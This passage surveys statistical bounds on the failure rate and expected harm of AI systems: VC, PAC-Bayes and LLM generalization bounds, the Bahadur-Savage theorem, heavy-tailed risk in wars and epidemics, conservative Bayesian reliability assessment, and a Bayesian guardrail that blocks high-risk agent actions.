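Counting labellings of the test queries is not quite enough, because the true error rate depends on all other queries as well. Seldin's proof therefore imagines a second sample of the same size. If a hypothesis does much better on the first sample than its true rate, it will probably also do much better on the first than on the second. The two samples together contain 2n queries, which the hypotheses can label in at most (2n)ᵈ + 1 ways. For each labelling, a random split into two halves is very unlikely to put nearly all the errors in one half. Applying the union bound to the labellings gives, for all hypotheses at once and with confidence 1 − δ,

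true rate ≤ observed rate + √(8 ln(2((2n)ᵈ + 1)/δ) / n)

This result holds even for uncountably many hypotheses and for any distribution of queries, but the bound is loose. If the company chooses a threshold that makes no errors on 3,000 queries, the bound on the filter's error rate is 18%. A sharper version for hypotheses that make no errors on the sample gives 1.2%, which is still twelve times the bound from a fresh test set of the same size.

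### Why VC bounds exclude nothing for large networks

The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights. If the VC dimension were one billion and the company had a billion test queries, the formula would give an upper bound of about 1,300%. A bound above 100% excludes nothing and is called vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports that standard bounds for deep learning are often vacuous for this reason.

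A vacuous VC bound is not evidence that the network is bad, because the bound has to hold for every hypothesis in the space. That includes networks that memorise the sample and get everything else wrong, even if training would never produce one.

### Paying only for the selection actually made

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far the data moved the choice, not on the size of the whole space. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces them to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and by McAllester. The company fixes a distribution π over models before the tests. Afterwards it picks another distribution, ρ, and answers each query with a model drawn from ρ. The penalty is KL(ρ‖π), which is the average under ρ of the logarithm of the density ratio of ρ to π. It is zero if the company ignores the results and keeps π. If no model in ρ failed in n tests, the average failure rate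 of these models is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most about

(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Suppose π gives equal probability to 1,000 candidates, and 500 of them pass all 3,000 tests. If the company draws at random from these 500, the penalty is ln 2, and the bound is 2.8 in 1,000. If it picks a specific one, the penalty is ln 1,000, and the bound rises to 4.9 in 1,000, even though the tests give no reason to prefer any of the 500. But the 2.8 in 1,000 bound applies to the average failure probability of the 500 models, and some of them may be much worse.

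The same formula works for uncountably many models, provided ρ is spread over a region of them. Putting all of ρ on a single model that has probability zero under π would make the penalty infinite.

### Bounds for language models

For language models, researchers usually combine PAC-Bayes with description length. Describing all the weights takes billions of bits, so they first compress the model. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, the largest of which had nearly a billion weights. They found that larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

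The compressed models behind these bounds wrote poor text, and the bounds depended on the number of documents in the training data, because the tokens within a document are not independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead, using martingales, which allow each step to depend on the ones before. There are far more tokens than documents, so the models needed less compression. This gave a non-vacuous bound for LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights.

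A non-vacuous guarantee can still be loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension* measures how well a model predicts the next token in bits, where fewer is better. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, scored 7.37 bits on the data, while random guessing would score 15.62. With 200,000 calibration samples, the guaranteed value was 14.84 bits, only slightly better than guessing. With 32,000 samples, it was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing and therefore vacuous.

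Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds much closer to the measured performance. They studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, using a base model with 4 billion weights. The base model was fixed in advance, so they only had to describe the changes that training made to it. They first trained a "teacher" without limiting its description length. They then trained a "student" with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded each of these numbers to one of five levels. The bound still holds because it depends only on the final model, not on how they found it.

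With 456,285 mathematics problems, the paper's formula lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 3 percentage points for a change that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and by about 98 for one that takes a million. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. The bounds assume new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

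These results are good evidence that the models learned something that carries over to new prompts. They are much less useful for rare failures, because a gap of several percentage points is too wide to distinguish a model that fails once in a hundred queries from one that fails once in a billion. If a finished model passed 456,285 fresh queries without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7 in a million. Zhu and colleagues note that the compression penalty also disappears from their bound when the evaluation data was not used to choose the model.

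### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem limits what any method can learn from a sample alone. In one version, there are 2n possible inputs, which can be labelled yes or no in any combination. For any learning method given n labelled inputs, some labelling makes its expected error at least 25%. Seldin's example is a rule that predicts from students' ID numbers whether their birthdays fall on even or odd dates. If the rule is based on memorised birthdays for at most half the students, its predictions for the rest are only guesses.

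Suppose, similarly, that a company trains a filter on 1,000 random draws from a pool of 2,000 queries, and that the dangerous queries follow no pattern. The filter can be right on every query in its training data, but it will not have seen about 61% of the pool and can only guess on those queries, so its error rate will be about 30%. Testing the finished filter on a few dozen new random draws from the pool would reveal this. The theorem limits what the company can learn about untested queries without assuming some pattern, but not how well it can measure the error rate of a finished filter.

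When the VC dimension is infinite, the same problem occurs at every sample size. Seldin proves that for any sample size n, there are a distribution and a labelling rule for which, with probability at least 12.5%, some hypothesis has a true error rate at least 12.5 percentage points above its observed one. A single margin that covers every hypothesis and every distribution therefore cannot shrink to zero as the number of tests grows.

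Bounds that differ between hypotheses are still possible. A decision tree labels a query using the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about it. The set of all trees, with no limit on the number of questions, has infinite VC dimension, but Seldin gives an Occam bound for it with weights that fall as the trees get deeper. If a tree makes no errors in 3,000 tests, the bound on its error rate with these weights is about 1% for a tree five questions deep and about 21% for one ten questions deep.

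### When the largest gap has no probability

The VC bound also assumes that the event "some hypothesis does much better on the tests than in reality" is measurable, meaning that it has a probability. This event is a union of events, one for each hypothesis. A union of countably many measurable events is always measurable, but a union of uncountably many may not be.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives an example that amounts to tossing uncountably many coins. In the standard construction, every measurable event depends on only countably many of the coins. The event that a particular coin lands heads is measurable, but the event that at least one does depends on all the coins, so it is not measurable.

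The VC bound can be false without this assumption. A classic example uses the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of counting numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it holds, we can order the numbers from 0 to 1 so that each has only countably many others before it. Let the queries be numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and let model t be safe on the queries that come before t in this order and fail on all others. Every model then fails with probability 1, because a countable set of queries has probability zero. But for any finite set of test queries, some t comes after all of them, so model t passes the test. The VC dimension is 1, since no model is safe on the later of two queries and fails on the earlier one. If the VC bound held, it would therefore be very unlikely that any of these models passed a long test, but some model always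 does.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) also uses the continuum hypothesis to construct a class that is not measurable as a whole, although each of its members is. It notes that learning rates cannot be defined when the events involved have no probability.

Several conditions rule out such cases. According to *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025), countably many parameter values cause no problem, because a supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) covers separable families, in which a countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every member. If the outputs vary continuously, the supremum over the whole family equals the supremum over this subset, so it is also measurable.

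*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that an even weaker condition is enough for the standard proof. This condition holds when the inputs and parameters come from well-behaved spaces, such as lists of real numbers, and the label is a Borel measurable function of both, which includes practically any function one can write as a formula. The event in the proof then has a probability, provided that subsets of probability-zero events also count as measurable. Neural networks with real-valued weights meet this condition, but the models in the example above do not, because they depend on an order that nobody can write down.

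### Learning problems that the axioms do not settle

For some learning problems, the standard axioms of mathematics, known as the ZFC axioms of set theory, do not determine whether a solution exists. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues found the first example in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), which they published in 2019 as *Learnability can be undecidable*.

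In this problem, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely or countably many points between 0 and 1. The learner sees a random sample and must name a finite set of points that contains nearly all the probability. Naming only the sampled points is not enough. If the distribution is spread evenly over a million points, a sample of 100 covers at most 0.01% of the probability.

The learning problem can be restated as a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends some of them to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. If the points are counting numbers, Alice can send only the largest, and Bob names every number up to it. The learning problem has a solution exactly when Alice never needs to send more than some fixed number of points.

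For real numbers, this depends on how many there are. The set of counting numbers has size ℵ₀, the next larger infinite size is ℵ₁, and so on. Ben-David and colleagues prove that Alice needs at most k points if and only if the size of the set is below ℵₖ. Under the continuum hypothesis, the set of real numbers has size ℵ₁, so two points are enough. But it is also consistent with ZFC that the set of real numbers is larger than every ℵₖ with finite k, in which case no fixed number of points is enough. ZFC can therefore neither prove nor refute that the problem is learnable.

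Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, warns against confusing this kind of undecidability with the kind in computer science, where no program can answer every instance of a question. The learners here can be any mathematical functions, including ones that no program can compute. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, objects that allowing arbitrary functions makes the result less dramatic than it sounds. He shows that no Borel measurable function solves the problem, whatever the size of the set of real numbers, and he would call this kind of learning impossible rather than undecidable. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on real numbers, and that for fractions, which are countable, Alice needs to send just one point.

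Independence from ZFC also arises when a learner sees only examples of one kind, as when a company has records of confirmed failures but none of confirmed safe outputs. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) constructs a hypothesis space of VC dimension 2 for which ZFC does not settle whether a learner can succeed without random choices, if its answer must also belong to the space. A learner that may make random choices provably succeeds. The paper also gives conditions that settle the question for every countable set of inputs. In ordinary learning, with examples of both kinds, finite VC dimension still determines which spaces are learnable.

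### Systems that run on finite computers

Neither non-measurable suprema nor undecidable learnability arises for models stored on real computers, because each such model is a finite text. There are only countably many finite texts, and every set of them can be assigned a probability. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidable case may not arise in practice.

A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. This number is finite, so the supremum of the gaps is the largest of them, and the ordinary union bound applies. But the number's natural logarithm is about 11 billion, so a company that could use the test results to choose any of these settings would need about 11 trillion tests without a failure to guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 if it fixed the settings before testing.

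## Can tests bound expected harm when harm has no upper limit?

The bounds so far limit how often a system fails, or the average of a score that cannot exceed 1. An insurer or regulator may care more about expected harm, which is the average harm across outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two systems each fail on one query in 10,000, and a failure costs $100 in the first system and $1 billion in the second. The expected harm per query is then one cent in the first and $100,000 in the second. A bound on the failure rate therefore does not bound expected harm unless something limits the cost of a single failure.

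Testers could instead record the loss on every query and take the average. But the average can be far too low if most of the expected harm comes from losses too rare to appear in the tests.

### A hidden failure of any size

If an otherwise harmless system fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per query, the chance that 10,000 tests all miss the failure is (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 90%. If the failure costs $1 billion, the expected harm is $10,000 per query. If it costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is $10 million per query. The cost doesn't change the 90%, so the expected harm can be arbitrarily large even when the tests will most likely find no failures.

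Running more tests does not remove the problem. Suppose we run a million tests, and the failure is 100 times rarer and 100 times more harmful than before. The tests again miss it about 90% of the time, and the expected harm is the same.

The average loss in a set of tests is correct on average over many repetitions, but almost every individual set gives a misleading figure. With the $1 billion failure, about 90% of testers would find an average loss of zero. Nearly all the others would see one failure and find an average loss of $100,000, ten times the true value.

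### The Bahadur-Savage theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no statistical method gets around this. Their theorem applies to any family of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution, and every mixture of two distributions is also in the family. Suppose a method produces a confidence set that contains the true mean with probability at least 95% under every distribution in the family. Then under each distribution, the set also contains any given real number with probability at least 95%, so a valid confidence interval cannot be informative.

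Harm is never negative, so its mean cannot be every real number, but a version of the argument still rules out upper bounds. Let U be an upper bound that is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution of harm with a finite mean. Let F be the distribution for the system on test, and let m be any amount, however large. We build a second distribution, G, which draws from F with probability 1 − ε and otherwise produces a loss so large that the mean of G is at least m. Under G, U can be below m at most 5% of the time. But with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, all n tests from G are simply draws from F. Therefore

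(1 − ε)ⁿ × P(U < m under F) ≤ 0.05

We can make ε as small as we like by making the loss larger, so U is also below m at most 5% of the time under F. This holds for every m, so U must be infinite at least 95% of the time, even if the system is harmless.

One valid method returns "no limit" with probability 95% and zero otherwise, without using the test results. No valid method returns a finite bound with probability greater than 5%.

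These results hold even if every distribution in the family has a finite variance and a largest possible loss, because the hidden failure causes a single, finite amount of harm. To bound expected harm, testers must know what the limit on harm is, not just that one exists. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, points out that the theorem also covers methods that make random choices or decide after each result whether to continue testing.

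The theorem is consistent with the law of large numbers, under which the average loss approaches the expected harm as the number of tests grows, provided the expected harm is finite. The number of tests needed to get close depends on the loss distribution, which the testers don't know.

Tests can still give a lower bound on expected harm. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) distinguishes methods that need bounded data from those that need only non-negative data. A simple method of the second kind uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches 20 times its mean at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the average loss in the tests is therefore a 95% lower bound on expected harm, so an average loss of $100 per query gives a bound of $5 per query. Without further assumptions, tests can thus show that a system's expected harm is too high, but not that it is acceptable.

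### Thresholds and quantiles

Testers can still bound the probability that a loss exceeds a chosen threshold, such as $1 million, by counting every larger loss as a failure. If no loss in 10,000 tests exceeds the threshold, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. Raising the threshold to $1 trillion does not lower this bound. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) proves a similar limit for methods that bound the probabilities for all thresholds at once. By its formula, a valid 95% method with 10,000 tests has at most a 5.5% chance of showing that the probability of a loss above some threshold, however high, is below 1 in 100,000.

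Tests can also bound quantiles of the loss. The 99th percentile is the level that at most 1% of queries exceed. In 299 tests, the chance that every loss is below the 99th percentile is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The largest loss in 299 tests is therefore a 95% upper bound on the 99th percentile, whatever the distribution. Testers who suspect that the largest value is a recording error can use the second largest instead, but then they need 473 tests.

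Bounding the 99.9th percentile of loss takes 2,995 tests, and 10,000 tests are enough to bound about the 99.97th. With 10,000 tests, no finite bound on a higher percentile holds for every distribution, because an unobserved failure could cause a larger loss than any observed. Even a perfect estimate of the 99.97th percentile would not show how bad the worst 0.03% of outcomes are, and these may account for nearly all the expected harm.

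### When the size of a loss has a known limit

A known cap on losses makes it possible to bound the mean. Romano and Wolf (2000) make this assumption because of the Bahadur-Savage theorem, as does *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025). The latter notes that Hoeffding's interval, which uses only the cap, can be much wider than necessary. Empirical Bernstein intervals also use the variation in the data. If no loss can exceed $1 billion and 10,000 tests show no loss at all, the upper bounds are:

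| Method | 95% upper bound on expected harm per query |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | $12 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | $860,000 |
| Cap multiplied by the zero-failure bound | $300,000 |

The last figure is close to the best possible bound, because the tests would have about a 5% chance of missing a failure that costs the full $1 billion and has a probability of just under 3 in 10,000. The bound is still very high for a system that may be harmless. Lowering it to one cent per query would take 300 billion tests without a loss.

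### When the variance has a known limit

A limit on the variance also limits the harm from hidden failures, because a rare loss can be large only if the variance is large too. Suppose the standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, is at most $1 million. A failure with probability 10⁻⁵ can then cost at most about $316 million, so it adds at most about $3,200 to the expected harm.

With such a limit, Chebyshev's inequality states that the average of n tests is within σ/√(nδ) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. This becomes very loose when δ is small. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, describe a better method for high confidence, called median-of-means. Testers divide the results into about 8 ln(1/δ) equal groups, take the average of each group and report the median of these averages. Each group's average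 is reasonably close to the true mean with probability at least 3/4. For the median to be far off, at least half the groups must be far off, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of groups. The error is at most

σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 tests and a standard deviation of $1 million, the guaranteed limits on the error are:

| Chance that the error is larger | Ordinary average | Median-of-means |
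|---|---|---|
| 5% | $45,000 | $98,000 |
| 0.1% | $316,000 | $149,000 |
| One in a million | $10 million | $210,000 |

Median-of-means has the worse guarantee at 95% confidence but a far better one at very high confidence. Lugosi and Mendelson also show that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses two distributions that usually give zero, one with a rare large positive value and the other with an equally rare large negative value. When the sample contains only zeros, no method can determine which distribution it came from.

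If the variance is infinite, the method still works given a limit on a lower moment, such as the average of the 1.1th power of the distance from the mean. But with a power of 1.1, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many tests, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

The tests can't establish the limit on the variance because, as Chen notes, Bahadur and Savage's argument applies to the variance as well as the mean. In the first example, the possible $1 billion failure gives the harm a standard deviation of about $3.2 million, but 90% of testers would observe zero variance. Assuming a standard deviation of at most $1 million simply excludes this failure.

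Median-of-means can also hide a failure that the tests found. If one of 10,000 tests shows a loss of $1 billion and the rest show none, only one group has a positive average, so the median is zero. This is acceptable if the assumed limit on the standard deviation is correct. But if that limit is $1 million, a loss this large would have at most about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, so testers should probably doubt the limit instead of ignoring the loss.

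### Conditional value-at-risk

Banks and insurers often use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 1%. Because CVaR ignores everyday results, a hidden catastrophic failure raises it more than it raises the ordinary mean. For example, a failure with probability 10⁻⁵ that costs $1 billion adds $10,000 to the mean. The same failure makes up one in 1,000 of the worst 1% of outcomes, so it adds $1 million to the CVaR, a hundred times as much.

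Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of a chosen worst fraction of losses, is never below the mean, so any upper bound on CVaR also bounds the mean from above. The Bahadur-Savage theorem therefore rules out a distribution-free upper bound on either. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) bounds quantiles without any information about the distribution, but its CVaR bounds require light tails. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) allows heavier tails if some moment is bounded. For losses with bounded variance, its formula implies that estimating the average of the worst 0.1% takes 100 times as many tests as estimating the average of the worst 1% to the same accuracy. The formula also contains a constant that depends on the unknown distribution.

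*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) uses a sample of past results to adjust a system so that its CVaR stays below a target, and suggests applying the method to language model alignment. Its guarantee requires that the order of the results carries no information and that losses only rise or only fall as the adjustable setting increases. Neither condition limits how large a loss outside the sample can be.

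### Deaths in war

The average number of deaths in a war is hard to estimate, even though the historical record contains hundreds of wars and no war can kill more people than are alive. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each, and scales the deaths to the 2015 world population of about 7.2 billion. Conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths averaged 17.7 million scaled deaths.

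Cirillo and Taleb argue that this figure is too low, because much of the true mean comes from wars so large that the record is unlikely to contain one. They estimated a tail index, which says how slowly the probability of extreme values falls off, of about 1.6. Any value above 1 implies an infinite mean, which the size of the population rules out. They therefore stretched the scale, replacing the number of deaths y by

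z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

where L is the threshold and H the world population. A war with 100 million deaths moves only to about 101 million on the new scale, but one with 3.6 billion moves to 5 billion, and the death of everyone moves to infinity. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution on this scale, converted it back to deaths and calculated its mean.

The result, called the shadow mean, was 36.9 million, or 2.08 times the average in the record. The ratio was 2.88 for a threshold of 50,000 scaled deaths and 1.85 for a threshold of one million. Without the scaling, the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 7.5. A chapter on the same work in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) states that the true mean is probably at least three times the observed one.

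Scaling strongly affects which wars matter most. China's Three Kingdoms wars of the third century killed about 38 million people by the estimate Cirillo and Taleb use, but count as about 1.35 billion deaths after scaling, six times the scaled total for the Second World War. Historical estimates are also unreliable, and Cirillo and Taleb say that one figure of 13 million deaths could be ten times too high. To check the effect of such errors, they repeatedly removed a random selection of up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold. The tail index stayed above 1 in more than 99% of these samples.

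In his talk *Pinker versus Taleb*, Spagat (2017) objects that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their data. He also doubts that a single unchanging process has produced wars from Boudica's revolt against the Romans to the present. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend, but they did not test the period after 1945 separately. Spagat compares this to a coin that gives 250 heads in 500 tosses, is then bent, and gives 35 heads in the next 50. A test of all 550 tosses would not detect the change. He reports that Aaron Clauset, in a separate analysis, could not rule out that the same process continued after 1945. He adds that the more peaceful pattern would have to last another 100 to 150 years to settle the matter. If the process did change, even an accurate estimate of the average over 2,000 years may be a poor guide to the next war.

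### Does a cap rescue the estimate?

Cirillo and Taleb's estimate is not very sensitive to the exact cap. Raising the cap from 7.2 to 9 billion people increases the shadow mean from 36.9 to 40.4 million. The estimate depends more on how the probability is distributed just below the cap, where there are no data.

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, shows this for epidemics, to which Cirillo and Taleb had applied the same method. He kept the tail index at about 1.6 but changed the form of the distribution near the cap of 8 billion deaths. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the means were:

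| Assumption about the largest epidemics | Mean deaths |
|---|---|
| Exponential decline that begins far below the cap | 2.7 million |
| Sudden cut-off at the cap | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale | 26.5 million |
| All probability beyond the cap moved onto the cap | 29.9 million |
| Average in the historical record | 14.0 million |

The historical average may therefore be too high or too low, depending on the assumption. In the fourth row, about one large epidemic in 700 kills everyone, and this outcome accounts for more than 11 million of the 29.9 million deaths.

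*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) presents smoothness as the main advantage of its transformation over a simple cut-off. Corral replies that the transformation makes the probability density rise without limit near the cap, and that nothing about epidemics justifies giving such a high probability to the death of nearly everyone. He also thinks the world population is a poor cap, because an epidemic might not be able to reach everybody.

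We cannot tell from the record which form is right, because the last three distributions in the table differ noticeably only above about a billion deaths, and the chance that any of 72 epidemics would be that large is about 1%. The heavy tail itself is also disputed. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) finds that a truncated log-normal distribution, whose mean is finite without any cap, fits the same data equally well or better. Corral concludes that calculating a mean from such data is pointless and that one should use other measures of risk.

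Using only the cap avoids having to choose a form, but the bound is then far too high to be useful. With 10,000 clean tests and a cap of 8 billion deaths, the 95% upper bound on expected harm is 2.4 million deaths per query. Lowering it to one death per billion queries would take 2.4 × 10¹⁹ clean tests, or about 66 million years at a billion tests a day. If we measure harm in money and set the cap at $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, 10,000 clean tests give a bound of $30 billion per query.

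An insurer can set a much lower cap by contract. If its policy pays at most $1 million in total, its expected payment cannot exceed $1 million, whatever the system does. The cap limits only the insurer's share of the harm, because any loss above $1 million falls on someone else.

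## What risk bounds does a prior over infinitely many hypotheses give?

A Bayesian analysis updates a prior with the test results. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the results under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A system's failure rate can be any number from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many hypotheses about it. Three reasonable-looking priors over these hypotheses can lead to very different forecasts from the same data.

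Suppose a system passes 10,000 independent tests and will then answer a million queries. A uniform prior gives equal weight to all failure rates. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, gives more weight to rates close to 0 and 1. A third prior puts half its weight on a failure rate of exactly 0 and spreads the other half uniformly.

| Prior | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the next million queries are clean |
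|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Half on "never fails" | 0 | 99.99% |

After n clean tests, the uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m queries are all clean. The first two priors give nearly the same upper bound, and the uniform prior reproduces the rule of three. But their forecasts for the next million queries differ by a factor of ten, because the forecasts depend on how each prior distributes probability over failure rates far too low for 10,000 tests to detect.

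### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a complete prior usually contains assumptions nobody can justify. An engineer may have good grounds for 80% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but infinitely many priors fit that statement. Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable answer given by any prior that fits.

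Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, simplify this search for an assessor who divides the possible failure rates into a finite number of intervals and states a probability for each. They prove that the worst prior puts all the probability of each interval on a single point, so finding it requires choosing only one number per interval instead of searching through every possible curve.

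Take an assessor who gives a weight of one half to "never fails" and says nothing about the other half. By the theorem, the worst prior puts that other half on a single failure rate x. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m queries are clean is then

(1 + (1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (1 + (1 − x)ⁿ)

For 10,000 tests and a million queries, this is lowest when x is about 5.3 in a million. A system with this failure rate has a 95% chance of passing the tests but only a 0.5% chance of getting through the next million queries. The conservative forecast is therefore 52%, compared with 99.99% when the other half of the prior was uniform. For other numbers of queries, it is:

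| Queries after 10,000 clean tests | Lowest chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 52% |

The forecast never falls below the 50% that the assessor gave to "never fails". But no number of tests without a failure can raise the worst-case probability of "never fails" above 50%, because the prior could put the other 50% on a failure rate too low for those tests to detect.

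The table supports expanding a deployment in stages, since a clean record is much stronger evidence of safety over the next 1,000 queries than over the next million. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method of this kind for self-driving cars, which Bishop and others call confidence bootstrapping. The first stages are small enough to limit the risk, and safe operation in each stage raises the conservative forecast of safety for later ones.

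### How much testing a prior belief can save

Prior confidence can also reduce the number of tests needed to support a claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. Under the formula of Zhao and colleagues, this requires about 8,300 tests without a failure. The rule of three requires 30,000, although its 95% is a frequentist confidence level rather than a degree of belief. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the formula requires about 32,700 tests, more than the rule of three. If the claim is stricter than the prior belief, for example that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, the conservative confidence is zero however many tests the system passes.

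A uniform prior is not the worst case, though it may look cautious. Salako and Muhammad ask how many clean tests would give a 99% chance that the next 46 queries are clean. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861 tests.

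If the assessor has stated only a probability for "never fails", a single failure rules that hypothesis out, and the worst prior then puts all the remaining probability on failure rates close to 100%. The conservative forecast falls to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it. To avoid this, the assessor must also be able to justify beliefs about small but nonzero failure rates.

Some prior beliefs also limit how much the evidence can raise confidence. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Including as many as 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its earlier setting raises the conservative confidence from 84% to 90%, where it levels off. The prior beliefs help determine that limit, so more driving in the old setting would hardly raise confidence further.

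The calculations above all assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by Salako and Muhammad, extends the method to tests that may be correlated and reports that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

An AI system that acts in the world may need a theory of how its actions lead to harm, rather than just a single failure rate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that checks each action before it is taken and blocks it if the risk is too high. The true probability of harm is unknown because the true theory is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on that probability that a computer could calculate from the data.

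Their hypothesis space is a finite or countably infinite set of theories. Each theory gives probabilities to the observations and to harm from any action in any context. The true theory must be in the set and have positive prior weight. Suppose there are four theories, each with a prior weight of 25%, and the data have changed their weights as follows:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability of harm from the action | Weight × probability |
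|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0.002 |
| C | 8% | 30% | 0.024 |
| D | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

The weighted average of the harm probabilities is 4.5%, which is far too low if C or D is true. Taking the highest probability, 90%, would be safe, but with infinitely many theories, at least one will nearly always predict disaster, whatever the action.

The paper's first result covers i.i.d. observations. If no two theories give the observations the same distribution, the weight of the true theory tends to 1 with probability 1. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability (C in the table). Once the true theory has the largest weight, another theory can have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. So after enough observations, the harm probability under the chosen theory is at least the true harm probability.

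The theorem gives no bound on how many observations are needed, so it is not a finite-sample guarantee. For rare failures, the number can be very large. Suppose the system never fails, and a rival hypothesis differs from the truth only in predicting one failure per million queries. Each test without a failure multiplies the rival's odds by 0.999999, so it takes about 4.6 million tests to reduce them a hundredfold.

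### Why the true theory rarely loses much weight

An agent's observations are usually not i.i.d., because they depend on its earlier actions. The posterior weight of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is still unlikely to fall very far.

Let w be the current weight of the true theory. Let p(z) be the probability it gives to the next observation z, and q(z) the average probability over all theories, using their current weights. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is w × p(z)/q(z), so

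1/(new weight) = (1/w) × q(z)/p(z)

The observation is drawn from p, so p cancels in the expected value of q(z)/p(z), leaving the sum of q(z) over the observations that can occur, which is at most 1. The expected value of 1/w therefore never rises, which makes 1/w a supermartingale.

By Ville's inequality (1939), a nonnegative supermartingale has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. For example, a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. Similarly, the weight of the true theory has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 1% of its prior weight. This bound covers the whole infinite run, so the guardrail can check the weights after every observation. The simple test bounds, by contrast, require testers to fix the number of tests in advance.

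To bound the probability of harm, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight. They keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. This always leaves a finite number of theories. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. As long as the true theory is kept, the highest harm probability under any kept theory is an upper bound on the true harm probability, at every time and in every context.

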